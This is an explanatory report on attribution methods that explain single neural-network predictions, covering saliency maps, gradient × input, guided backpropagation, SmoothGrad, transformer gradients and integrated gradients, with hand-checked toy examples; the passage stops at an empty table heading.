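# Gradient attribution, DeepLIFT and class activation mapping: explaining single predictions from inside a deep network

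## What is being explained, and what the methods read from the network

Gradient attribution, DeepLIFT and class activation mapping explain a single prediction of a trained neural network. Given one input, such as a photograph, and one output, such as the network's score for "dog", each method calculates how much each part of the input contributed to that output. Researchers developed most of these methods between 2013 and 2017, after a network called AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs by a wide margin. In *Salience Maps*, Bau (2024) says the methods are needed because a deep network's computation is long and hard to follow, and because its inputs are very small things, like pixels, that mean little individually.

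### One model, one input, one score

An explanation of this kind is *local*, meaning that it concerns one input and makes no claim about how the model treats inputs in general. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) contrasts this with what it calls the "ensemble view", which identifies the variables that are useful across a whole dataset. One of its examples uses 150 iris flowers, each with four measurements, and a classifier that separates *Iris versicolor* from two other species. Petal length and width together matter most, but the reason differs between flowers. An *Iris setosa* falls outside *versicolor* because its petals are smaller, and an *Iris virginica* does so because its petals are larger. A single ranking of variables for the whole dataset would put petal size at the top but would not show this difference.

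Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) give the definition that most of the literature shares in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. A network takes N input numbers, called input features, and produces C output numbers. An *attribution* for one of those outputs is a list of N numbers, each giving one feature's contribution to that output. The number is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. For an image, the attributions have the same layout as the pixels, so they can be overlaid on the image as a *heatmap*, often with red for positive and blue for negative.

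An explanation of a prediction describes how the model behaves, whether or not that behaviour is sensible. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. Their explanation of one prediction gave high weight to the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word came from the message headers. It appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation is correct, even though it looks absurd, because the classifier did rely on that word. Ribeiro and colleagues require any explanation to have *local fidelity*, meaning that it must match how the model behaves near the input, but it need not match how a person would decide.

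### Forward and backward through a network

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its *weights*, adds up the results along with a constant called the *bias*, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. In the networks discussed here, that function is usually the *ReLU*, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. Training sets the weights and biases, and attribution methods do not change them.

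Networks for images mostly use *convolutional* layers. A filter, which is a small grid of weights, slides across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The resulting grid of activations, called a *feature map*, shows where in the image the filter's pattern occurs. Despite the name, feature maps are internal to the network and are not input features. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) studies a network that takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. Its lowest layer has 96 filters of 7 by 7, and its highest convolutional layer produces 256 feature maps of 6 by 6. Each cell in these maps covers a large patch of the image and responds to something complex, such as a dog's face. The layers above are fully connected, which means that every unit receives every value from the layer below and the spatial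 arrangement is lost.

The top of the network produces one score for each class, called the *logit*. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each by the sum of all the exponentials. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.88. If the second logit falls to −2, the first class's probability rises to 0.98, although its own logit has not changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, generated images to maximise a class's logit rather than its probability, because the probability can be raised by suppressing the other classes. Many attribution methods also use logits, but not all do. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define attribution for an output between 0 and 1, which fits a probability.

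Computing the output from the input, layer by layer, is the *forward pass*. The *backward pass* runs the other way and computes derivatives: how fast the chosen output changes when some earlier quantity changes slightly. Take a toy network with two inputs, two hidden units and one score:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

S = 3h₁ + h₂

In the forward pass at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the weighted sums inside the two ReLUs are 4 and −1, so h₁ = 4, h₂ = 0 and S = 12.

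The backward pass starts from S, whose derivatives with respect to h₁ and h₂ are the weights 3 and 1. The ReLU in h₁ had a positive input, so its slope is 1 and the 3 passes through unchanged. The ReLU in h₂ had a negative input, so its output stays at zero and its slope is 0. Only the path through h₁ contributes, and there x₁ has weight 2 and x₂ has weight −1. The derivatives of S are therefore 3 × 2 = 6 for x₁ and 3 × (−1) = −3 for x₂. Raising x₁ by 0.01 would raise S by 0.06.

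This is the chain rule, which multiplies the derivatives along each path from a feature to the output and then adds up the results. The backward pass doesn't have to compute each path separately, because it reuses the result at each unit for everything below. It needs only the weights and a record from the forward pass of which ReLUs were on. Training uses the same procedure, called backpropagation, to compute derivatives with respect to the weights. Gradient attribution continues the backward pass down to the pixels. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021) point out in *Review of white box methods for explanations of convolutional neural networks* that training doesn't need this last step, because it doesn't adjust the image.

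### What access to the weights buys

*Occlusion* explains a prediction using only the network's inputs and outputs. Zeiler and Fergus covered part of a photograph with a grey square, ran the network again, and repeated this with the square in every position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball was still in view, the network's top label became "tennis ball".

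Methods that need nothing more are *model-agnostic*. *Model-aware* methods use the network's weights, activations or derivatives. *Multicriteria interpretability driven Deep Learning* (2021) uses the terms in this sense, while Ayyar and colleagues prefer "black box" and "white box" for the same distinction.

The simplest form of occlusion, which Ancona and colleagues call Occlusion-1, sets one feature at a time to zero and records how far the output falls. In the toy network, S falls from 12 to 1 when x₁ becomes zero and rises from 12 to 15 when x₂ does, so the scores are 11 and −3. A derivative describes the effect of small changes, but deleting a feature is often a large change. Multiplying the derivative for x₁, 6, by the 2 units removed gives 12, but the score is 11 because h₂ switches on when x₁ becomes zero and adds 1 back to S.

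The number of runs grows with the number of features. Two features took two extra forward passes, but an image of 224 by 224 pixels would take 50,176, one per pixel. A larger square moved in bigger steps reduces this to hundreds of runs per image, by Bau's estimate, but produces a coarser map. Some more elaborate variants need hours for a single image, according to Ancona and colleagues.

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, is another model-agnostic approach. For an image it works like this:

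1. Divide the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and record the model's output for every copy.
3. Fit a simple linear model that predicts those outputs from which patches are present, counting copies close to the original more heavily and allowing only a handful of patches a nonzero coefficient.

The coefficients are the explanation. In 2016, computing them for one prediction from 5,000 altered copies of the input took a laptop under three seconds for a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for Inception, an image network from Google. Hardware has improved a lot since, but the method still has to run the model once for every altered copy.

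A single backward pass computes the derivatives for all the features. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that computing all the derivatives of one output takes less than six times as much computation as the output itself, and typically two to three times as much. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, says it is often four to five times as much. Neither figure grows with the number of inputs. When the survey timed the backward method on a function from physics with 50 variables, it took about twice as long as computing the function. Estimating the same derivatives by changing each variable slightly and recomputing the function took almost 29 times as long as computing it once. The backward method needs extra memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate values from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

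Anyone who can run a network can estimate its derivatives by nudging the input features one at a time, even without access to the weights. Access makes it possible to compute all the derivatives together by backpropagation, and for an input with 50,000 features this makes the difference between a practical method and an impractical one. Access also makes it possible to study the inside of the network. Ayyar and colleagues object that black-box methods can reveal that a classifier relies on an odd region of the image, but not which layers or filters are responsible.

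Model-agnostic methods also have advantages. The same code works on a random forest, a neural network or a model hosted on someone else's computers. According to *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026), LIME and SHAP (which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features) are still widely used when access to the model is limited or when one method has to cover several kinds of model. An occlusion score is also easy to interpret, because it measures how much the output changed when the input was changed. Ancona and colleagues concede that the results of a backward pass are hard to tie to a particular change in the output.

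That plain meaning still depends on the size of the square and on what replaces the deleted pixels, and grey is an arbitrary choice. When Ancona and colleagues varied the size on one image, the heatmap concentrated on the main subject only with the larger squares.

The three families in this report are all model-aware, and they differ in what they read:

- *Gradient scores* read the derivatives of the chosen output with respect to the input features, either at the input itself or at several points on the way to it.
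- *DeepLIFT*, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, reads the activation of every unit twice, for the actual input and for a *reference* input that stands for the absence of signal, and passes the differences back to the features.
- *Class activation maps*, from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, read the feature maps of a late convolutional layer and add them up, each with a weight for its importance to the class. Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, obtains the weights from derivatives and so needs only part of a backward pass.

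Class activation maps fit the definition of attribution only loosely, because they score regions of the photograph instead of single pixels. The scores are for cells of a coarse grid, which software then enlarges to the size of the photograph. The weights on the feature maps are essential, because a strongly active feature map doesn't necessarily influence the classification. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's examples, a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the car, while the classification depended most on the wheel.

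### A network small enough to check by hand

Real networks are too large for anyone to know in advance what the right attribution would be. The rest of this report therefore comes back repeatedly to a network with two inputs and a single ReLU, which Shrikumar and colleagues used to illustrate a difficulty for several methods at once:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

The hidden unit has a weight of −1 on each input and a bias of 1. The output is 1 minus the value of that unit. With inputs of zero or one there are four cases:

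| x₁ | x₂ | 1 − x₁ − x₂ | After ReLU | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The output equals x₁ + x₂ until the sum reaches 1, and stays at 1 for larger sums. When the inputs are zeros and ones, this is a logical "or", so one input of 1 is enough and a second adds nothing. An image classifier could easily behave the same way on a photograph that shows two wheels of a car, if one wheel is enough for a confident answer.

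The input to explain is (1, 1), where y = 1. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause. The natural input for that comparison here is (0, 0), where y = 0. Changing both values from 0 to 1 raises y by 1, and the task is to divide that rise between them.

Occlusion does badly at this. Setting either x₁ or x₂ to zero on its own leaves y at 1, so both features score zero, even though removing them together takes away the entire output. If they are removed in sequence, the first to go appears to contribute nothing and the second appears to contribute the full 1, regardless of the order. But x₁ and x₂ play identical roles in the formula and have the same value, which suggests that each should get half the credit.

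## Scores from the gradient at the input

The simplest model-aware score is the derivative itself. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues drew the derivatives of a class logit as a picture, which they called a *saliency map*. They started from a linear model, whose score for class c on an image I is

S_c(I) = w·I + b

In such a model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters to the class. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it well very close to a given image. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the logit at that image, together called the *gradient*. A colour pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, and the saliency map shows the largest of their absolute values.

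A bright spot on the map is therefore a pixel where a small change moves the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and they roughly do. They used saliency maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, with a network trained on class labels but not on boxes. Because the maps may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, they used a colour-segmentation program to extend the bright areas to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Their five guesses all missed on 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on boxes.

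Dropping the sign loses information. In the toy network with S = 3h₁ + h₂, the derivatives at (2, 1) were 6 and −3. A saliency map shows 6 and 3, so it doesn't show that raising x₂ lowers the output. For this reason, Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison of methods.

For photographs, discarding the sign of the derivatives can lose less information than it seems to. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a ball, whose pixels have negative derivatives if it is dark on a bright background and positive ones if it is white on a dark background. The pixels are evidence for "ball" in both cases. Smilkov and colleagues found absolute values clearer on ImageNet photographs, but signed values meaningful for handwritten digits, which are always white on black.

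### Gradient × input

The sign of a derivative shows which way the score would move if the feature grew. It doesn't show whether the feature, at its present value, has raised the score or lowered it. *Gradient × input* tries to capture this by multiplying each derivative by the feature's value:

attribution of xᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts someone's total capital in ten years from two investments:

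C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the gradient ranks x₂ first. Suppose the person has put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂. Gradient × input gives 1.05 × 100,000 = 105,000 for x₁ and 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 for x₂, so it ranks x₁ first. (The paper misprints the second product as 1,000, though its total of 115,000 is right.) Both rankings are correct, because another dollar would return more in x₂, but most of the $115,000 came from x₁. Ancona and colleagues call the derivative a "local" attribution and the product a "global" one, although both concern a single input.

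In this linear model the products add up to the output, but in a ReLU network the biases also contribute. The toy network's products at (2, 1) are 2 × 6 = 12 and 1 × (−3) = −3, which sum to 9, whereas S is 12. The missing 3 is h₁'s bias of 1 times its output weight of 3. The network's score at (0, 0) is also 3, so the products satisfy *completeness* here, meaning that they sum to the score at the input minus the score at a reference of zero. This holds because h₁ stays active and h₂ stays at zero between (0, 0) and (2, 1), so the network behaves like a linear model there.

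Shrikumar and colleagues observe that gradient × input implicitly uses zero as its reference, although nobody chooses it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the method as a one-step version of integrated gradients, which averages the derivative along a path from a reference to the input. This reference matters for images, where zero often encodes black. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a black pixel then always scores zero, so the heatmap for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. They also warn that the sharper look of these heatmaps may come from the photograph, because an edge in the picture appears in the product even if the derivatives have no edge there.

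### Saturation and thresholding

In the example network, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), the ReLU is off at (1, 1), so both derivatives are zero. Their products with the inputs are also zero, so neither method gives x₁ or x₂ any credit for the output of 1. This is *saturation*, where the features have raised the output but small further changes to them have no effect. At (0.4, 0.4), both derivatives are 1 and gradient × input gives each feature 0.4, so both methods give higher scores than at (1, 1) even though y is only 0.8.

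Occlusion also gave two zeros at (1, 1), but only because either input can substitute for the other. The gradient can wrongly give a zero even when the network has only one input. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) uses the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 the output is 1 and the derivative is 0. Setting x to zero lowers the output to 0, so occlusion correctly gives x a score of 1.

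*Thresholding* is a failure at the point where a ReLU switches on. Shrikumar and colleagues show it with a single unit that has a bias of −10, so that y = ReLU(x − 10):

| x | y | Derivative | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 10.01 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 12 |

As x passes 10, the output barely changes, but the attribution jumps from 0 to just over 10. The attributions still add up to the output if we assign −10 to the bias, but a heatmap can't show the bias. In a network with many such units, two almost identical images can have quite different heatmaps.

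### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Two other methods use the same backward pass as a saliency map except at each ReLU. Zeiler and Fergus introduced the first, *deconvolution*, to show what the units inside a network respond to. Simonyan and colleagues showed that it matches ordinary backpropagation everywhere except at the ReLUs. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a network without max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and deconvolution gave no recognisable pictures from its higher layers. In *Striving for Simplicity*, they combined the ReLU rules of backpropagation and deconvolution into a second method, *guided backpropagation*.

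The ordinary gradient lets a signal through a ReLU if the unit was on in the forward pass. Deconvolution ignores the forward pass and lets the signal through if it is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both. For signals of 2 and −2 coming down from the layer above, the results are:

| Unit in forward pass | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
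| on | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| on | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| off | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| off | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A negative signal means the unit's activity lowers the score. Springenberg and colleagues discard it because they want to see only what activates the unit they are studying. They acknowledge that the result is no longer a true gradient.

The pictures become sharper because less cancels out. In an ordinary backward pass, each pixel receives positive and negative contributions from many units, and their sum often looks like speckle. Without the negative signals, the filters that matched the image reinforce each other. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analyse a small, untrained convolutional network with random weights. They show that if the network has enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately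 reproduces the input image for any class. The method adds up, with positive weights, only the filters that responded to each patch of the image. A random filter that responds to a patch resembles it slightly, and the average of many such filters resembles it closely. The ordinary gradient of the same network is random noise, as expected for random weights.

The proof covers untrained networks, but Nie and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a trained one, VGG-16. They gave it a photograph of a tabby cat and computed maps for several randomly chosen classes. The saliency map changed greatly from class to class, while the maps from the other two methods barely changed. Much of the detail in those maps therefore seems to come from the photograph rather than the network's decision. Later experiments with randomized weights tested this idea.

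Discarding negative signals also hides evidence against a class. Suppose a network's score for "dog" is ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), where x₁ detects a dog's snout and x₂ detects a cat's whiskers. If both are 1, the derivatives are 1 and −1. Guided backpropagation gives 1 and 0, so the explanation omits the whiskers.

Discarding negative values can also hide evidence *for* a class. In the example network, the output falls as the hidden unit rises, and the hidden unit falls as the inputs rise. At (0.4, 0.4) the derivative for each input is (−1) × (−1) = 1. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation discard the first −1, so they give both inputs a score of zero, both here and for every other pair of input values.

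### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues kept the true gradient and looked for the source of its speckle. They moved an image a tiny distance in a random direction and plotted the derivatives for one pixel along the way. To a person, the first and last images look identical, and the network classified every image in between correctly. The derivatives still changed a great deal. Smilkov and colleagues concluded that a local average should be more meaningful than the gradient at any single point, and called their method *SmoothGrad*:

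SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + ε₁) + M(x + ε₂) + … + M(x + εₙ)]

M(x) is the gradient map for the image x, and each ε is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, added to every pixel. On the Inception v3 network, a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values generally gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. The group also judged by eye whether the method helped, without correct answers to compare the maps with. They inspected 200 random images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than the raw gradient's.

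If the maps keep their signs, SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of a smoothed model, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. The smoothed model's output for an image is the original network's average output over noisy copies of that image. SmoothGrad therefore accurately describes a function slightly different from the original network. This no longer holds if absolute values are taken before averaging.

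Smoothing reduces the thresholding problem but does little about saturation. For the unit with a bias of −10 and noise with σ = 1, the average derivative is 0.16 at x = 9, 0.5 at x = 10 and 0.84 at x = 11, so it rises gradually instead of jumping at x = 10. In the example network at (1, 1), the derivatives are nonzero only if the noise pushes x₁ + x₂ below 1. With σ = 0.2, this happens in about two samples out of 10,000, so both scores stay close to zero.

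Adding noise to the image also introduces some noise into the scores. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), some noisy copies contain pixel values outside the valid range, where the gradient has little to do with real images. In its experiment, the proportion of this extra noise was as high as 12.6%.

### Why raw gradients look noisy

Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the speckle is meaningless or accurately shows that the network depends on scattered pixels. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, lean towards the second view. They trained sets of networks that differed only in their activation function, which ranged from a smoothed ReLU to a close approximation of the standard one. On three image datasets, the gradient maps contained more fine detail when the function had a sharper corner. They also prove that,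 for data like images, where neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, abrupt changes in the network's output reappear as fine detail in its gradient.

On this account, SmoothGrad makes a map easier to read by removing true information about the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues measure this loss as an "explanation gap", the difference in fine detail between the gradients of the original network and those of its smoothed stand-in. Training the network with a smoother activation function gives cleaner raw gradients, so there is less to remove afterwards. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) also uses training, and not only the explanation method, to improve maps. Other researchers call the rapid variation of the gradient in deep ReLU networks "shattered gradients". *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on weather forecasting models,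 treats this variation as the cause of the noise and SmoothGrad as a remedy.

Some of the pattern comes from the network's architecture. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 2 by 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. The filter moves two pixels at a time, so each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight. The derivative of the summed output is therefore 1 for three pixels in every square and −1 for the fourth, which makes a regular grid across the image. These derivatives are correct, but the grid would be the same for any photograph, so it can't help explain a particular prediction. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) traces similar checkerboards mainly to max-pooling, which sends the whole backward signal to the pixel with the largest value and nothing to its neighbours. The paper's remedy is to filter out the finest detail.

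### Gradients in vision transformers

Many current image classifiers are *vision transformers*. They cut the image into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers, and mix these lists in *attention* layers. In these layers, each patch receives a weighted average of information from all the patches, with weights the network computes from the image.

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) explain in *LibraGrad* why this causes trouble for gradient × input. Near almost any input, a ReLU network is a linear function plus a constant, so the products and the bias terms add up to the output. A transformer also multiplies and divides quantities that all depend on the input, so the sum no longer matches the output. For x × x at x = 3, the output is 9 but the derivative is 6, so gradient × input gives 18, twice the output. For a/b with a = 6 and b = 2, the output is 3, but the products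 are 6 × 0.5 = 3 and 2 × (−1.5) = −3, which add up to zero. Transformers contain many such divisions because their normalisation layers divide by the standard deviation of the values they receive.

LibraGrad fixes this by treating some of these quantities, including the attention weights and the divisors, as constants in the backward pass. In the division above, a then gets 3 and b gets nothing. Mehri and colleagues tested this on a standard vision transformer, ViT-B, by deleting the highest-scoring parts of each image first and measuring the damage to the model's predictions. Averaged over four datasets, gradient × input improved only from 37.0 to 38.1, compared with 26.9 for a random ranking. A method that adds up gradient × input over all the layers and biases improved from 48.1 to 62.8.

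*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) splits the derivative of each layer into two terms. The first describes what the layer does to its input with the attention weights held fixed, and the second describes how those weights would change if the input changed. DAVE drops the second term because it can change sharply when the image changes slightly. It then rotates the image by up to 20 degrees, adds a little noise, computes a map and rotates the map back. It averages 50 such maps and multiplies the result by the input to get the attribution. Patterns caused by the grid of patches don't turn with the image, so the averaging suppresses them.

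On ViT-B, DAVE's highest-scoring point fell on the object 60.2% of the time, compared with 32.7% for gradient × input and 34.3% for SmoothGrad. DAVE led the best method designed for transformers by only 1.8 percentage points on this model, but its lead reached 11.9 points on another. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) uses a different attribution method that also holds the attention weights fixed. When the full gradient was let through the attention layers instead, that method's localisation score fell from 0.711 to 0.624.

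These scores are higher for maps that highlight the object, which is not necessarily what the network relied on. Wróbel and colleagues also ran a deletion test, removing the lowest-scoring pixels first, and the class probability stayed highest with DAVE's ranking. But they acknowledge that the grid patterns they remove contribute to the model's behaviour. A method that treats the attention weights as constants also leaves out any effect a patch has by directing the network's attention to another patch.

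## Integrated gradients: averaging along a path from a reference

At (1, 1) the example network's output is flat, so the gradient there is zero. The slope that raised the output from 0 to 1 lies between the reference and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore compute the gradient at every point on the straight line from the reference to the input. Their method, *integrated gradients*, averages each feature's derivative along the line and multiplies it by the distance the feature has moved:

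attribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here F is the network's output, x is the input and x′ is the reference. The number α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. If the reference is a black image, the points on the line are copies of the photograph at increasing brightness, from black to normal.

In the example network, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α), where x₁ + x₂ = 2α. Both derivatives are 1 until the ReLU turns off at α = 0.5, and 0 after that. The average derivative is 0.5 and each input has moved by 1, so each gets a score of 0.5. The scores add up to the full rise in y, and the two identical inputs get equal credit.

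Integrated gradients also removes the jump caused by thresholding. For y = ReLU(x − 10) with a reference of 0, the derivative is 1 on only the last sixth of the path from 0 to x = 12, so the attribution is 12 × 1/6 = 2. At x = 10.01 the attribution is 0.01. Gradient × input gave 12 and 10.01 for the same two inputs.

### Why the attributions add up

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) be the network's output at the point α on the line. By the chain rule, its slope is

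g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the attributions, which therefore equals F(x) − F(x′).

ReLUs complicate this proof because they have a corner where the derivative doesn't exist. Sundararajan and colleagues required only that the output be continuous and have derivatives almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is not enough. Cantor's staircase meets both requirements, yet it climbs from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness under two stronger conditions. The output must never change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input, which holds for ordinary ReLU networks, and it must have derivatives at almost every point of the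 line itself.

The gradient may not exist along the line from the reference to the input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) with the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). The function has no gradient where x₁ = x₂, which is true everywhere on this line, so the attributions are undefined. They are defined for inputs on either side of the line, but x₁ gets all the credit at (1, 0.99) and x₂ gets all of it at (0.99, 1). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that ReLU and max functions can make the attributions this sensitive to the input. If the network's gradient changes smoothly, there is a limit to how fast the attributions can change.

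### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method by *axioms*, properties that any attribution ought to have. They had looked for an experimental test, but none could separate a bad attribution method from a misbehaving network or from the effects of feeding it altered images. The axioms are:

- *Sensitivity*: if the input and the reference differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution.
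- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however they are built.
- *Completeness*, as above: the attributions sum to the difference in output.
- *Linearity*: if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- *Dummy*: a feature that never affects the output gets zero. The 2017 paper calls this sensitivity(b).
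- *Symmetry*: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference, they get equal attributions.

Integrated gradients satisfies all six properties. It is implementation invariant because derivatives depend only on the function a network computes, and linear because the derivative of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the derivatives. A feature with no effect has a derivative of zero everywhere, so it gets zero attribution. Two symmetric features that start and end with equal values stay equal along the line, so their derivatives are equal too. Sensitivity follows from completeness, because when only one feature changes, the others get zero and that feature gets the whole difference in output. The plain gradient fails sensitivity when the network is saturated, and DeepLIFT fails implementation invariance.

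### Is the straight line the only choice?

A *path method* integrates the derivatives along any route from the reference to the input. Completeness also holds for curved routes, so the attributions always have the same total, but how it is split among the inputs can depend on the route. In the example network, if x₁ goes from 0 to 1 before x₂ moves, x₁ gets the full 1 and x₂ gets nothing, while moving x₂ first gives the opposite result.

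Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with the function x₁x₂ and paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The credit for x₁ is the area of the unit square below the path, and the credit for x₂ is the area above it. The straight line gives each input a half, while the curve x₂ = x₁² gives x₁ a third and x₂ two thirds.

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that integrated gradients is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry. They took the first claim from a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman on sharing the cost of a joint project among its participants.

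"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" acknowledges that the Shapley–Shubik method also qualifies if averaging over several paths is allowed. This method switches the features one at a time from their reference values to their input values, and averages each feature's effect over every possible order. In the example network, it also gives each input 0.5. But for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, and there are far too many orders to run them all.

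Neither claim holds as stated. Friedman's theorem assumes that greater demand never lowers the cost and that nobody's share is negative. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that a network's output can fall as well as rise, so attributions must be allowed to be negative. Once they are, paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms, but the theorem covers only paths on which each feature moves in one direction.

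For example, take x₁x₂ again, with a path that goes once around the unit square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). This path gives x₁ a score of −1 and x₂ a score of 2. The scores still sum to 1, but the −1 makes no sense, because raising x₁ never lowers the output on the square.

Lundstrom and colleagues rule out such results with another axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*. If moving features from the reference towards the input can never lower the output, no feature may get a negative score. For smooth networks, the only methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are path methods whose paths never double back, and averages of these methods. The result extends to ReLU networks if the paths don't run along creases. It is an open question whether the original four axioms allow anything other than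 path methods and their averages.

The claim about symmetry fails for a simpler reason. Lerma and Lucas show that the axiom only concerns features whose values equal each other in both the reference and the input. In all other cases the path can curve. They admit that their counterexample is artificial, and they see no reason to give up straight lines.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later proved corrected versions. One adds *affine scale invariance*, which requires the attributions to stay the same if a feature's units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Integrated gradients is the only method using a single path that never doubles back to satisfy both affine scale invariance and symmetry. Another result shows that, among all attribution methods that use a reference, only integrated gradients satisfies a set of axioms that includes *proportionality*, which requires each feature's credit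 to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero.

The example network illustrates proportionality because it depends only on x₁ + x₂. At (1, 3), integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 0.25 and x₂ a score of 0.75. Shapley–Shubik gives each 0.5, because either input alone would have produced the same output. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a reference of zero, integrated gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the credit and Shapley–Shubik gives it half.

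The axioms therefore don't determine which method to choose. A proportional split is reasonable if the features are amounts of the same thing, while an equal split fits better if the question is whether each feature would have been enough alone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely to exist, and they concede that proportionality seems more natural for investors sharing a profit than for the inputs of a network. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, add that the axioms don't show whether the reference or the line was a good choice.

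### Computing the integral

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

attribution of xᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, 2, …, m

Each point needs one forward and one backward pass. The points are fixed in advance, so many can be processed together. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral. For a highly nonlinear translation network, they used 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to the difference in output, and using more steps if they don't.

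The example network shows how the error shrinks:

| Steps | Score for each input | Sum | Error in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
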